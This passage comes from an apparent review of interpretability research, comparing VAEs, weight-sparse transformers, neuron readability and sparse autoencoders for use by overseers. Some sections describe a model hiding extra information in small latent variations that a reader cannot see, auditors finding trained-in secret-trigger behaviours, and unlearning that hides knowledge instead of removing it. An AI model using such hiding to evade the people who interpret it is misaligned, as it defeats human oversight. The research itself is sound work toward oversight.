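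The loss also doesn't favour matching a single coordinate of the residual stream to a concept. Rotating the whole residual stream leaves the predictions unchanged if all the weights that write to it and read from it are adjusted to compensate, at least in designs whose normalisation depends only on the vector's length. In a VAE, a similar rotation of the latent space can change the loss because the noise is diagonal. Rotating a transformer's MLP neurons would change its predictions, because the network applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately. If any single numbers in a transformer are readable, they are more likely to be neurons than coordinates of the residual stream.

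Traversals don't carry over well to transformers. A researcher can change one coordinate of an activation and watch the next-token probabilities change, but this shows the effect on only one prediction, while a VAE's decoder shows the whole image. Transformer activations also have no prior for judging how large a change is reasonable, whereas a VAE latent has a natural range of about −3 to 3.

Researchers can change a model's behaviour by adding a steering vector to its activations, and the effect can depend heavily on the strength they use. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steered a language model towards four different tasks at four different strengths. Someone who tested only one strength and named the direction after the result would have missed the other three tasks. Hewitt also found pairs of vectors that each steered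 well for one task but steered for an unrelated task when added together. These vectors came from a deliberate search, so they show that a direction can have several meanings but not how common this is.

The last obstacle is that neither KL divergence nor mutual information gives a useful rate for an activation. The KL formula for one latent contains the term −ln σ², which grows without limit as the noise σ approaches zero. An activation has no noise, so its KL divergence from any smooth prior is infinite. The mutual information between text and activation is finite because text is made of discrete tokens. But if no two texts produce exactly the same vector, it equals the entropy of the text, no matter how thoroughly the layer has scrambled the content.

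A researcher can get a meaningful number by adding noise or rounding, but the result then depends largely on the noise level or precision chosen. For an activation with 4,096 coordinates, assuming noise ten times smaller raises the rate by about 9,400 nats. Rounding each coordinate to 16 bits caps the information at 65,536 bits, regardless of what the model has learned.

### Compression measured by clustering

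In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) got a finite rate by sorting words into clusters and keeping only which cluster each word belonged to. They used 1,049 items in 34 categories from three classic psychology studies, in which people had rated how typical each item was of its category (a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin). They extracted vectors for these items from more than 40 models with 300 million to 72 billion parameters, and grouped them with k-means, an algorithm that looks for clusters with little spread.

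The information a clustering keeps about the items is

bits kept = log₂(number of items) − average of log₂(size of each item's cluster)

Sorting eight animals into two groups of four keeps 3 − 2 = 1 bit. Distortion is the average squared distance from an item's vector to the centre of its cluster. Shani and colleagues scored a clustering as bits + beta × distortion, with beta set to 1. Here beta multiplies the distortion, so raising beta favours less compression, the reverse of its effect in a beta-VAE.

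The models' clusters matched human categories fairly well. Agreement averaged about 0.55 at each model's best layer, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The models were much worse at capturing how typical people consider an item to be of its category. In most models, the similarity between an item's vector and the vector for its category name correlated below 0.2 with people's typicality ratings.

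The models' clusters also had a lower combined score than the human categories at every number of clusters tested, which Shani and colleagues interpret as aggressive compression at the expense of nuance. Part of this result follows from the method, because k-means searches for the groups with the least spread in a model's own vectors. People formed their categories without using those vectors, so the human categories were likely to have higher distortion whatever the model had learned.

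The evidence on whether compression brings a model closer to human concepts is mixed. Encoder models such as BERT, which read a whole passage at once, had lower distortion for a given number of bits than models that predict the next token. They also matched human judgments of typicality more closely, despite being far smaller. But within a model, the layers that separated categories best matched those judgments less closely than the input vectors did. Nobody varied compression while holding the rest of the model fixed, so the differences could have other causes. A model could also match human categories without having any readable coordinates.

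### Superposition as lossy compression

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, measured how many features a layer packs into each neuron. They first fitted a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds each activation from a few entries of a large dictionary. They then calculated each entry's share p of the total activation across many inputs, and from these shares an effective number of features:

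F = e^H, where H = −Σ p ln p

Their measure of superposition is F divided by the number of neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons and the autoencoder finds five features. If all five have equal shares, F is 5 and the measure is 2.5. If one feature accounts for 60% of the activation and the others for 10% each, F falls to 3.4 and the measure to 1.7. On their account, a value above 1 means that features have to interfere with each other.

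In toy models with known features, the measure correlated at 0.94 with the true amount of superposition. It is less certain in real networks, where it depends on what the autoencoder finds. H describes how evenly activation is divided among features, not how much an activation reveals about the input, so the measure isn't a rate in the VAE sense.

If superposition makes networks hard to read, more of this kind of compression should make neurons less readable. Bereska and colleagues trained image classifiers to resist adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a network. Earlier work had found that this training makes features more interpretable, so superposition should have fallen. It did fall when the task was hard or the network was small, but the number of effective features rose on simple tasks with capacity to spare. The experiments didn't measure readability, so they can't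 settle whether more superposition makes neurons less readable, but they don't support a simple rule in either direction.

### Training a transformer with almost no connections

Researchers can also constrain a transformer while it learns. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* by setting most of a model's weights to zero. If each neuron has only a few connections, the model is less able to spread one concept over many neurons.

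The models resemble GPT-2 and were trained on Python code. Most had eight layers, with a residual stream of 2,048 numbers. After every training step, the program kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. It kept all the weights at first, then gradually fewer over the first half of training, until the sparsest models had about one nonzero weight in 1,000. The program also zeroed about three quarters of the activations at most points in the network.

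The number of nonzero weights serves as the rate here, and the researchers set it directly. It limits how complex the model's connections can be, whereas beta, the weight on the KL penalty, controls how much information a code carries about each input. The activations are still noiseless real numbers, and no term in the loss penalizes the information in them.

To measure interpretability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two possible next tokens. In one, it has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that could still do the task when every other part was frozen at its average activation. The sparse model's circuits had roughly one sixteenth as many connections as those of an ordinary dense model that predicted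 code about equally well. Freezing only the circuit severely damaged performance, so the model was using it.

A small circuit isn't necessarily easy to understand, so the researchers also studied the circuits for three tasks by hand, spending about a day on each. The circuit for quotation marks needs only nine connections. One neuron detects that a quotation mark is present, and another records whether it is single or double. An attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string.

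A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It marks each opening bracket, averages the marks over all the preceding text to estimate the nesting depth, and applies a threshold. If this account is right, the model should fail on a long nested list, because the extra text dilutes the average. The full model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. An unmatched bracket in a comment also caused an error, as the account implied. This is a much stronger result than a good matching score, because the account correctly predicted errors that nobody had looked for.

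The table shows how many other connections these parts have.

| Task | Parts in the explanation | All connections to and from those parts |
|---|---|---|
| Closing a quotation | 4 | 41 |
| Counting brackets | 6 | 283 |
| Remembering a variable's type | 7 | 100 |

Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could have worked out the quotation circuit without knowing the task beforehand, but they think this would be hard for the other two circuits. That is a serious limitation for an overseer, who may not know which behaviour to look for. The researchers also chose these three tasks because their circuits looked simple, so the circuits for the remaining 17 tasks may be harder to explain.

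Even in these models, some parts respond to several concepts, especially in circuits for harder tasks. Others carry information in how strongly they activate. For example, one activation in the bracket circuit takes different values for text outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list, so knowing when it is active isn't enough to interpret it. The test for circuits is also lenient, because freezing a part at its average disturbs the model less than replacing it with values from other inputs.

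### What sparse weights cost

For a model of a given total size, zeroing more weights makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse, which is the same kind of trade-off as between rate and distortion. Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed makes the circuits smaller and the predictions better, because the model has more ways to arrange its connections and each neuron has fewer of them. Training on more text improved predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

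The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. This is partly because graphics processors work fastest on solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros break up the blocks. Gao and colleagues expect better software to narrow the gap but not close it. They also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, so they do not expect to train frontier models this way. They think a more realistic goal is a series of interpretable models up to about the ability of GPT-3, which researchers could study to learn what patterns to look for in larger models.

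Another option is to train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with small networks called bridges that translate between their activations. In one test, the team changed the sparse model's record of which quotation mark had opened a string and translated this change into the dense model, which became much more likely to close the string with the other mark. A similar test on another task had a weaker effect. These results are preliminary, but they suggest that a sparse model could help overseers study one important behaviour, such as deception, in a model too large to make sparse.

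*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) applies the idea to single weights. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in these models have their own explanations, far more than in dense models. In a dense model, one weight can contribute to many circuits in different ways, so it has no single explanation.

### Choosing the concepts in advance

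In a concept bottleneck model, people choose what the units should mean before training starts. They label examples with concepts, and the network has to predict those concepts and base its answer on them. The essay *A Taxonomy of Training-Time Interpretability* warns that any bottleneck may discard information that turns out to matter. It adds that a model can meet a numerical target for interpretability without becoming easier to understand. For example, a neuron that fires on a single arbitrary token would count as monosemantic but could still be meaningless to a person.

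Models can also encode extra information in units whose meaning looks fixed. Cunningham showed this with an autoencoder that had to store a string of binary digits in half as many latents. A penalty encouraged each latent to equal one digit from the first half of the string. The latents stayed close to those digits, but small variations around them encoded the second half. A latent of 0.97 and one of 1.03 would both look like a 1 to a reader, but the decoder could treat them differently. This is possible because numbers without noise have no limit on their precision. The noise in a VAE would blur such small differences unless the model incurred a larger KL penalty to encode them more precisely.

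Cunningham removed most of the hidden digits by training eight autoencoders, each of which hid them in its own way. A new encoder then had to work with a decoder chosen at random from the eight, so it could reliably pass on only what they all encoded in the same way. The method would fail if separate autoencoders hid the digits in the same way. The experiment also used only random digits.

### Are ordinary neurons already readable?

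These constraints are worth imposing only if ordinary models are hard to read. Anthropic (2023) made the usual argument that they are hard to read because many neurons are polysemantic, so the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. The best-known example is a neuron in an image model that fires for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2026, several groups challenged this view without adding a compression penalty to the models they studied.

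In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and called them poles. In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, roughly 90% of poles had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and about 2 to 4% remained unexplained. Two studies from 2023 reported much lower interpretability. In one, the typical neuron of a small language model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and in the other, only about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable. The studies used different models and criteria, so the difference doesn't measure progress.

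Cammarata attributes many apparent mixtures to how neurons grow during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the original letters. Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think its inputs were unrelated. The 90% figure therefore depends heavily on judgment, since a reader has to decide what counts as one job and whether to include weak activations. Cammarata says the figure is a rough guide and shouldn't become a target.

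The essay's most relevant evidence on compression comes from retraining the image model at sizes that differed by a factor of up to 300. Neurons in the smaller models covered broader concepts, not several unrelated ones. For example, a smaller model had one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger models had separate neurons for specific kinds. If this holds for language models, an overseer of a model with too few neurons would see less detail but could still read the neurons. This would resemble a VAE with a small information budget more than superposition.

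Tigges and colleagues ran more systematic tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of many specialised subnetworks called experts. Silencing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the experts raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron. Given these descriptions, another model could predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage, but the comparison was with random text, which makes the task fairly easy.

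In a harder test, the model used a description to simulate the neuron's activations token by token when it was firing strongly. Replacing a silenced neuron's activations with these simulated values undid 73% of the repairable damage. The descriptions therefore capture much of what a neuron does when it fires strongly. They are less precise for weaker activations, and Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

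Larger models also have more neurons to read for each token, as inneratom-ai found by allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss in other models. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about 286,000, although in another family the count grew only 1.4-fold from the smallest model to the largest. Tigges and colleagues left out a subnetwork that processes every token, which accounts for some of the apparent sparsity in their model. Including it raises the share of active neurons needed to stay within the limit to 12%, from the 7.8% they reported for the experts alone.

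### Reading what a neuron writes

Looking at a neuron's output can explain why it fires on inputs that seem unrelated. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that fires both for a question about password-cracking software and for one about the author of a Gospel. It makes the word "John" more likely in both cases, because the answers are John the Ripper and John. An automated description of when the neuron fires had missed this connection.

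They read these outputs with a tool called the J-lens. Elie explains in *J-space, open models* that the tool nudges the residual stream at one layer, records how the final layer responds, and averages over many texts. The result shows which words a direction tends to make more likely. This partly replaces the missing decoder, but because the result is an average, it could miss a neuron whose effect depends on the context.

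In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model, so an overseer would not need a new dictionary for every layer. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact. Even if a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once, that doesn't show that a person could combine thousands of such contributions into a correct explanation of a model's answer.

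Tests on safety tasks better show what an overseer gains. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons from open models to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also changed a model's behaviour about as well as trained steering methods did.

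Neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained into models, such as responses to a secret trigger. This task is closer to an overseer's job than rating how sensible a neuron looks, because it has a right answer. The auditor compared each neuron with its counterpart in the model before that extra training. Someone without the earlier model, or looking for a behaviour it already had, would not have this advantage.

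The same method exposed a problem with "unlearning", which is meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge. Most of the unlearning techniques that Shone and Dunlap tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Testing only the model's answers could have missed this.

Neurons may also work as well as learned features for tracing how a model reaches an answer. Arora, Wu and colleagues (*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, 2026) found that neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computations as the features of sparse autoencoders do. This weakens one reason for training a sparse autoencoder, since neurons are already part of the model and using their activations introduces no reconstruction error.

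Some researchers doubt that any of this makes large models much easier to understand. According to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models. Hilton's estimate is compatible with most neurons having one main function, because researchers could know what each neuron does and still understand very little about how they all work together.

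The newer findings also concern MLP neurons, and superposition may still affect the residual stream. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that it probably does, because the residual stream has to carry the results of many layers at once and so needs more compression. Linsefors also argues that superposition in the neurons as well would cause too much interference. If that is right, an overseer could read many neurons directly but would still need a way to separate the features in the vectors that pass between layers.

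## Sparse autoencoders and the price of single-concept features

The sparse autoencoder (SAE), which Bereska and colleagues used to count those features, is a standard tool for separating them. Researchers train it to reconstruct activations recorded on a large amount of text, and hope each direction in its dictionary will correspond to one concept.

*Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) is a collection of SAEs for seven open language models. In the 27-billion-parameter model, an activation has 5,120 numbers and the dictionary has about 80,000 directions, but each reconstruction uses only 50 or 100 of those directions. When a Qwen model included Chinese text in an English answer, the team looked through the most active latents, found one for Chinese, and suppressed that latent to remove the unwanted text.

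### The SAE loss beside the beta-VAE loss

The encoder multiplies an activation by a matrix, adds a constant to each result and sets the low results to zero. The values that remain are the latents, and none of them is negative. The decoder multiplies each latent by its direction in the dictionary and adds everything up. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give the standard loss as

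loss = squared error + λ × (sum of the latents)

where λ (lambda) is a weight that the researcher chooses, like beta.

| | Beta-VAE | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Input | An image or a text | An activation from a trained model |
| Distortion | Negative log probability of the input | Squared error |
| Rate | Average KL divergence from the prior | Number of active latents, or their sum |
| What the researcher sets | Beta | λ, or the number of active latents |
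| Size of the code | Usually smaller than the input | Usually many times larger |
| Noise in the code | Yes | No |

The distortion terms are nearly the same, since a VAE with a fixed decoder variance also uses squared error, but the rates differ much more. The sum of the latents stands in for the number of active ones, which is hard to minimise directly because it changes in jumps. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, penalise the number itself, with approximate gradients, and aim for 80 or 160 active latents. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest latents and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty.

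Penalising the sum of the latents weakens the surviving concepts, much as a high beta does in a linear VAE, while penalising the number of active latents removes weak concepts and leaves the others unchanged. Suppose a concept has strength x along its direction and nothing else is present. If the penalty is λ times the sum, the best value for the latent is x − λ/2, or zero if x is below λ/2. If the penalty is λ for each active latent, the best value is x, or zero if x² is below λ. With λ at 1, a concept of strength 2 is reconstructed as 1.5 under the sum penalty and as 2 under the count penalty. The sum penalty also works only if every direction has a fixed length. Otherwise training could shrink all the latents and lengthen their directions to compensate, lowering the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

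In a VAE, the independent noise in each latent favours one rotation of the code. An SAE has no such noise, but sparsity can also favour one rotation. If two concepts rarely occur together and each has its own latent, usually only one of the two latents is active. In a rotated code, both would have to be active whenever either concept appeared. This argument fails when the concepts often occur together.

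Without noise, the number of active latents doesn't limit how much information the code holds, so an SAE could hide extra information in its latents, as Cunningham's autoencoder did. Some researchers have added a KL term to SAEs, which again limits the code's information, measured in nats.

SAEs are practical because anyone can fit one to an open model without changing the model or its capabilities. But nothing in the model's own training made its activations easy to decompose. The model also keeps running on its original activations, so it can use information that the SAE fails to reconstruct and that an overseer reading the latents would miss.

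### What the reconstruction leaves out

One way to measure this loss is to replace the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and see how much worse it predicts text. Write H for the model's normal prediction loss, H* for its loss with reconstructions, and H₀ for its loss when zeros replace the activations. Then

loss recovered = (H₀ − H*) / (H₀ − H)

A score of 1 means that the reconstructions did not raise the model's loss on average. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) reports scores of 0.991 to 0.993 for SAEs with 65,536 latents on a middle layer of Qwen3-8B. The scale is generous because its baseline replaces all of the layer's activations with zeros, which is extremely destructive. If zeroing the layer raised the loss by 10 nats per token, a score of 0.992 would mean that the reconstructions raised it by 0.08 nats per token on average. Because the score is an average over ordinary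 text, it could also stay high if the reconstructions lost something the model rarely needs.

Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee legible latents either. *Size Doesn't Matter* compared a standard SAE with two versions whose encoders use cosine similarity, which depends on an activation's direction and not its length. All three did about equally well when their reconstructions replaced the model's activations. But the single most relevant latent identified a labelled concept with 67% accuracy in the standard SAE and 81% in the other two.

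Another common measure is the fraction of variance explained (FVE), the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction reproduces. An FVE of 1 means the reconstruction is perfect, and 0 means it is no better than always using the average activation. He et al. found that going from 80 to 160 active latents barely changed the FVE but generally improved the model's predictions when the reconstructions replaced the original activations. The extra latents seem to capture details that account for little of the variance but affect the model's predictions.

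The FVE can also be badly misleading. Many language models have "massive activations", huge values in a few coordinates at a few positions in the text. These can put almost all the variance along a single direction, so most of an SAE's FVE comes from reconstructing that direction. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96% of the variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. Across the models they tested, standard SAEs missed 12 to 33% of the variance outside that direction. If the dominant direction accounts for a share w of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost exactly, the FVE understates the error outside that direction by a factor of about 1/(1 − w). These SAEs were fairly small, and the problem is milder in many published SAEs because their developers rescale the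 activations first. *Qwen-Scope* leaves out extremely large activations for a similar reason.

Delisle and Tan then ranked latents by how much the model's loss rose when they removed each one. In the five worst-affected models, an average of 43 to 48 of the top 50 latents had no close match in a second SAE trained from a different random start, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 latents picked at random. They traced this to how a TopK SAE limits the number of active latents but not their size, which lets many different sets of latents rebuild the dominant direction with equal loss.

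A small penalty on the sum of the latents mostly broke the tie. In GPT-2, the share of top latents that recurred rose from 6% to 95%, while the sparsity and the error outside the dominant direction changed by less than 1%. The choice of penalty can therefore greatly change which latents an overseer sees, even when it barely affects rate or distortion. Removing the dominant direction before training also worked, but across the whole dictionary only 44 to 68% of latents recurred. An overseer can therefore still get substantially different lists of concepts from two SAEs trained on the same activations.

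### Counting the bits in a sparse code

The number of active latents is a crude measure of rate because it ignores how long it takes to say which latents they are. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, suggest measuring the length of the whole message instead. Imagine a sender who has to transmit activations to a receiver who already has the decoder. For each active latent, the sender has to transmit its position in the dictionary and its value. With L active latents out of D, and B bits for each value, the message needs at most about

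L × (B + log₂ D) bits

For a published GPT-2 SAE with 65 active latents out of 25,000 and 7 bits per value, this comes to 65 × (7 + 14.6), or about 1,405 bits per token. About two thirds of those bits identify the active latents, and the rest give their values. Sending GPT-2's 768 original numbers at the same precision would take 5,376 bits. As Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge, this comparison is biased towards the SAE, because its reconstruction explains only 93% of the variance.

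They also consider the opposite extreme, a dictionary with one entry for every possible text of 128 tokens. Only one latent would be active at a time, so this code would be as sparse as possible by the usual measure, but it would just be a list of memorised inputs. Ayonrinde and colleagues give its length as 13,993 bits because they multiply the two terms in the brackets instead of adding them. The correct figure is about 2,006 bits. This is still longer than the SAE's message, so their conclusion that the best code is sparse, but not as sparse as possible, still holds.

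A short message can still be hard to understand, so "Interpretability as Compression" adds a requirement called independent additivity. A person should be able to understand each latent separately, and the explanation of several active latents together should be the sum of their individual explanations. The decoder of an ordinary SAE has this property because it just adds directions. A more complicated decoder might allow shorter messages, but the meaning of one latent could then depend on thousands of others.

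Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten digits by training SAEs of different widths and sparsities to the same reconstruction error. The features looked like small spots or fragments when many latents were active, and like whole digits copied from the dataset when very few were. The SAE with the shortest message had features that looked like pen strokes, which several digits can share. The result is encouraging, but the evidence that strokes are more interpretable comes from looking at the pictures, and nobody tested whether the stroke features helped a reader answer questions.

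Message length can also help us decide when to split one feature into several. Suppose concepts A and B are each present in 10% of inputs. An SAE can give each concept its own latent, or use three latents for "A without B", "B without A" and "both". The second option has fewer active latents on average, because it needs only one when both concepts are present. The table compares the message lengths of the two options, measured by the entropy of each latent.

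| Both present in | Latents | Average number active | Message (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of inputs (no correlation) | A, B | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| 1% of inputs (no correlation) | A only, B only, both | 0.19 | 0.95 |
| 8% of inputs (strong correlation) | A, B | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| 8% of inputs (strong correlation) | A only, B only, both | 0.12 | 0.69 |

When the concepts are unrelated, counting active latents favours the unnecessary third latent, while message length narrowly favours keeping two. When they usually occur together, both measures favour three. Message length therefore reduces but does not eliminate the pressure to merge concepts. Choosing an SAE by message length also takes a lot of compute, because it requires training many SAEs and comparing them.

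### How interpretability scores change with sparsity

*SAEBench* is the largest comparison of SAEs on measures other than reconstruction. Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on two language models, with 4,000 to 65,000 latents and between 20 and 1,000 of them active. They scored the SAEs in several ways:

- **Automated interpretability.** A language model describes a latent after reading passages that activate it, then uses the description to predict which new passages will activate it.
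- **Sparse probing.** A classifier tries to identify a labelled concept, such as the language of a text, from one latent or a few.
- **Absorption.** This measures how often a latent fails to activate for its concept because a more specific latent has taken over.
- **Spurious correlation removal (SCR).** A classifier has learned to confuse two concepts, such as profession and gender. The score is how much it improves when the researchers remove the latents for the unwanted concept.
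- **Targeted probe perturbation (TPP).** The researchers remove the latents for one concept and check whether only the classifier for that concept gets worse.
- **RAVEL.** The researchers change latents to alter one fact, such as which country Paris is in, and check that related facts stay the same.
- **Unlearning.** They suppress latents to make the model forget hazardous biology without losing other knowledge.

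As with beta, no single setting was best on every measure. Automated interpretability scores often improved with fewer active latents and with larger dictionaries. But more active latents gave better reconstructions, better RAVEL and TPP scores, and less absorption. Sparse probing and SCR scores were sometimes highest with an intermediate number of active latents. Karvonen and colleagues recommend 50 to 150 active latents as a compromise.

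Absorption shows how sparsity can produce a latent that looks clear but misleads. Every pig is a mammal, so activating both a "pig" latent and a "mammal" latent is redundant. The code becomes sparser if the "mammal" latent comes to mean "mammal except pig". For example, a latent for words starting with S might work for 95% of them and fail on an arbitrary 5%. A description of this latent would be nearly right and score well in a prediction test, but an overseer who relied on the latent to find every case would miss some without warning. Larger dictionaries made absorption worse in almost every design.

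The exception was the Matryoshka SAE, which learns broad and specific features at the same time by nesting smaller dictionaries inside larger ones. It hardly had this problem, and it did best on most of the measures in the usual range of sparsity. Its reconstructions were slightly worse than those of several other designs, so someone choosing an SAE by sparsity and reconstruction alone would have rejected it.

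The automated interpretability score is also less impressive than it looks. It tests each latent on 14 passages, 10 chosen at random and 4 that activate the latent. Most latents are inactive on most text, so always answering "no" would usually be right about 71% of the time. Karvonen and colleagues found that SAE latents scored well above neurons and PCA directions, so the descriptions do contain some information. But when they fitted SAEs to a language model with random weights, the scores were only slightly lower than for the trained model. Sparse probing showed a much larger difference. A good automated score is therefore weak evidence about what a model has learned, which supports the warning by Méloux and colleagues.

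### Comparisons with nearly random directions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, first tested whether SAEs recover the right features from data whose features are known. They created artificial activations of 100 numbers each by adding together an average of 20 out of 3,200 features. Some features were much more common than others, as is probably true in language models. They then trained four kinds of SAE with as many latents as there were features and the right number active. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, and the fourth, a TopK SAE, recovered 43%. The features the SAEs recovered were almost exclusively the most common ones.

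A sparse autoencoder can miss rare features because they contribute little to the average error, much as a linear VAE drops small factors. This makes rare behaviours harder for an overseer to find. A dictionary can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well without containing the concepts that produced them.

With real activations nobody knows the true features, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with handicapped versions. Some had random directions that training could not change. Others had random encoders, which meant that chance largely determined which inputs activated each latent. In a milder version, the directions could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. These are the headline results on Gemma-2-2B:

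| Measure | Ordinary SAEs | Handicapped SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing (RAVEL) | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The gaps are small, but the milder version still leaves room for learning. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a learned component 0.6 times its total length. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so a component of that size is enough to turn the direction noticeably towards a useful feature. The stricter versions did worse on several measures. With completely fixed directions, SAEs explained only 58% of the variance and scored 0.57 to 0.62 on causal editing. With random encoders, only about 30% of the latents had an automated interpretability score above 0.7.

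Probing was the main exception, since fixed random directions sometimes did as well as learned ones. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some are bound to match a labelled concept by chance. The results show that a high score means little without a random baseline to compare it with. They don't show that SAEs learn nothing, and Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticising the evaluations, not the method itself.

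### Rate, distortion and polysemanticity

These tests leave open why a well-trained SAE would mix concepts in the first place. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, argue that mixing can be the best solution to the problem the loss sets. They assume that an activation is a sum of concept directions, each either present or absent, and define three quantities:

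- The rate R is the average number of active latents.
- The distortion D is the average squared error.
- The polysemanticity P measures how far the SAE's directions are from single concepts.

P is 1 minus the squared cosine similarity between an SAE direction and its closest concept, averaged over all SAE directions in the dictionary. A direction that matches one concept exactly contributes 0, while a direction halfway between two concepts at right angles contributes 0.5, because its squared cosine similarity with each is 0.5.

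Mencattini and colleagues then define R*(D₀, P₀) as the lowest rate that any SAE of a given kind can reach with distortion at most D₀ and polysemanticity at most P₀. Their first theorem is that this rate never increases when P₀ increases. Every SAE that meets a strict limit on polysemanticity also meets a looser one, so loosening the limit can only add candidates and can't raise the lowest rate. The same argument applies to the lowest distortion at a fixed rate.

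This theorem requires no assumptions about the concepts, but it shows only that restricting a model to single-concept latents can't improve the best trade-off between rate and distortion. The restriction may leave that trade-off unchanged, and Mencattini and colleagues accept that it does for some data.

To calculate a price, they use a toy model with four main simplifications:

1. The concepts are at right angles to each other.
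2. The encoder and decoder have no added constants.
3. In a single-concept SAE, the encoder and decoder use the same directions.
4. Every direction in the SAE is a plain sum of one or more concepts, with no fractions.

The third doesn't worsen performance, because they prove that such an SAE does at least as well as any other single-concept SAE in the toy model. The first is a big restriction, because it rules out the superposition that SAEs are meant to undo.

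Under these assumptions, a single-concept SAE that never adds an absent concept obeys a simple identity:

R + D = average number of concepts present

Each concept that is present either activates its latent, which adds 1 to the rate, or is missing from the reconstruction, which adds 1 to the distortion (the squared error). Reducing the rate therefore increases the distortion by the same amount. The sum of rate and distortion is also constant in the ideal VAEs that Alemi and colleagues described, though it is measured in nats. A latent that combines two concepts can improve on this one-for-one trade-off, because it can reproduce both while adding only 1 to the rate.

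### Three concepts and two latents

Suppose there are three concepts, i, j and k, but the SAE has only two latents. Each row of the table gives the probability that exactly the concepts listed in it are present.

| Concepts present | Probability |
|---|---|
| i only | 0.10 |
| j only | 0.05 |
| k only | 0.20 |
| i and j | 0.15 |
| i and k | 0.05 |
| j and k | 0.05 |
| i, j and k | 0.05 |
| None | 0.35 |

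In total, i is present in 35% of inputs, j in 30% and k in 35%, so the average number of concepts per input is 1.00. The best single-concept dictionary leaves out the least common concept, j. Its error of 0.30 and rate of 0.70 add up to 1.00, as the identity requires.

Suppose the latent for i is replaced with a joint latent that activates only when i and j are both present and adds both to the reconstruction. The errors come from inputs that contain exactly one of i and j: "i only" (0.10), "j only" (0.05), "i and k" (0.05) and "j and k" (0.05), for a total error of 0.25. The joint latent is active in 20% of inputs and the latent for k in 35%, so the rate is 0.55.

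| Dictionary | Error | Rate | Polysemanticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| i and k | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0 |
| j and k | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0 |
| i and j | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0 |
| i+j jointly, and k | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.25 |

The dictionary with the joint latent has both the lowest error and the lowest rate, so training would favour it. To reduce the error to 0.25, a single-concept SAE would need a third latent and, by the identity, a rate of at least 0.75.

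The general condition is easy to interpret. Compared with a latent for i alone, the joint latent gains whenever i and j are both present, because j is no longer missing. It loses whenever i is present without j. In symbols, the joint latent wins if

p(ij) + p(ijk) > p(i) + p(ik)

which here is 0.20 > 0.15. In other words, merging lowers the error if j accompanies i more than half the time. This doesn't require the concepts to be correlated. Two independent concepts that are each present in 60% of inputs also meet the condition, which is why Mencattini and colleagues attribute mixing to how often concepts occur together and not to correlation. In real text, most concepts are far rarer than this, so the condition probably holds mainly for related ones.

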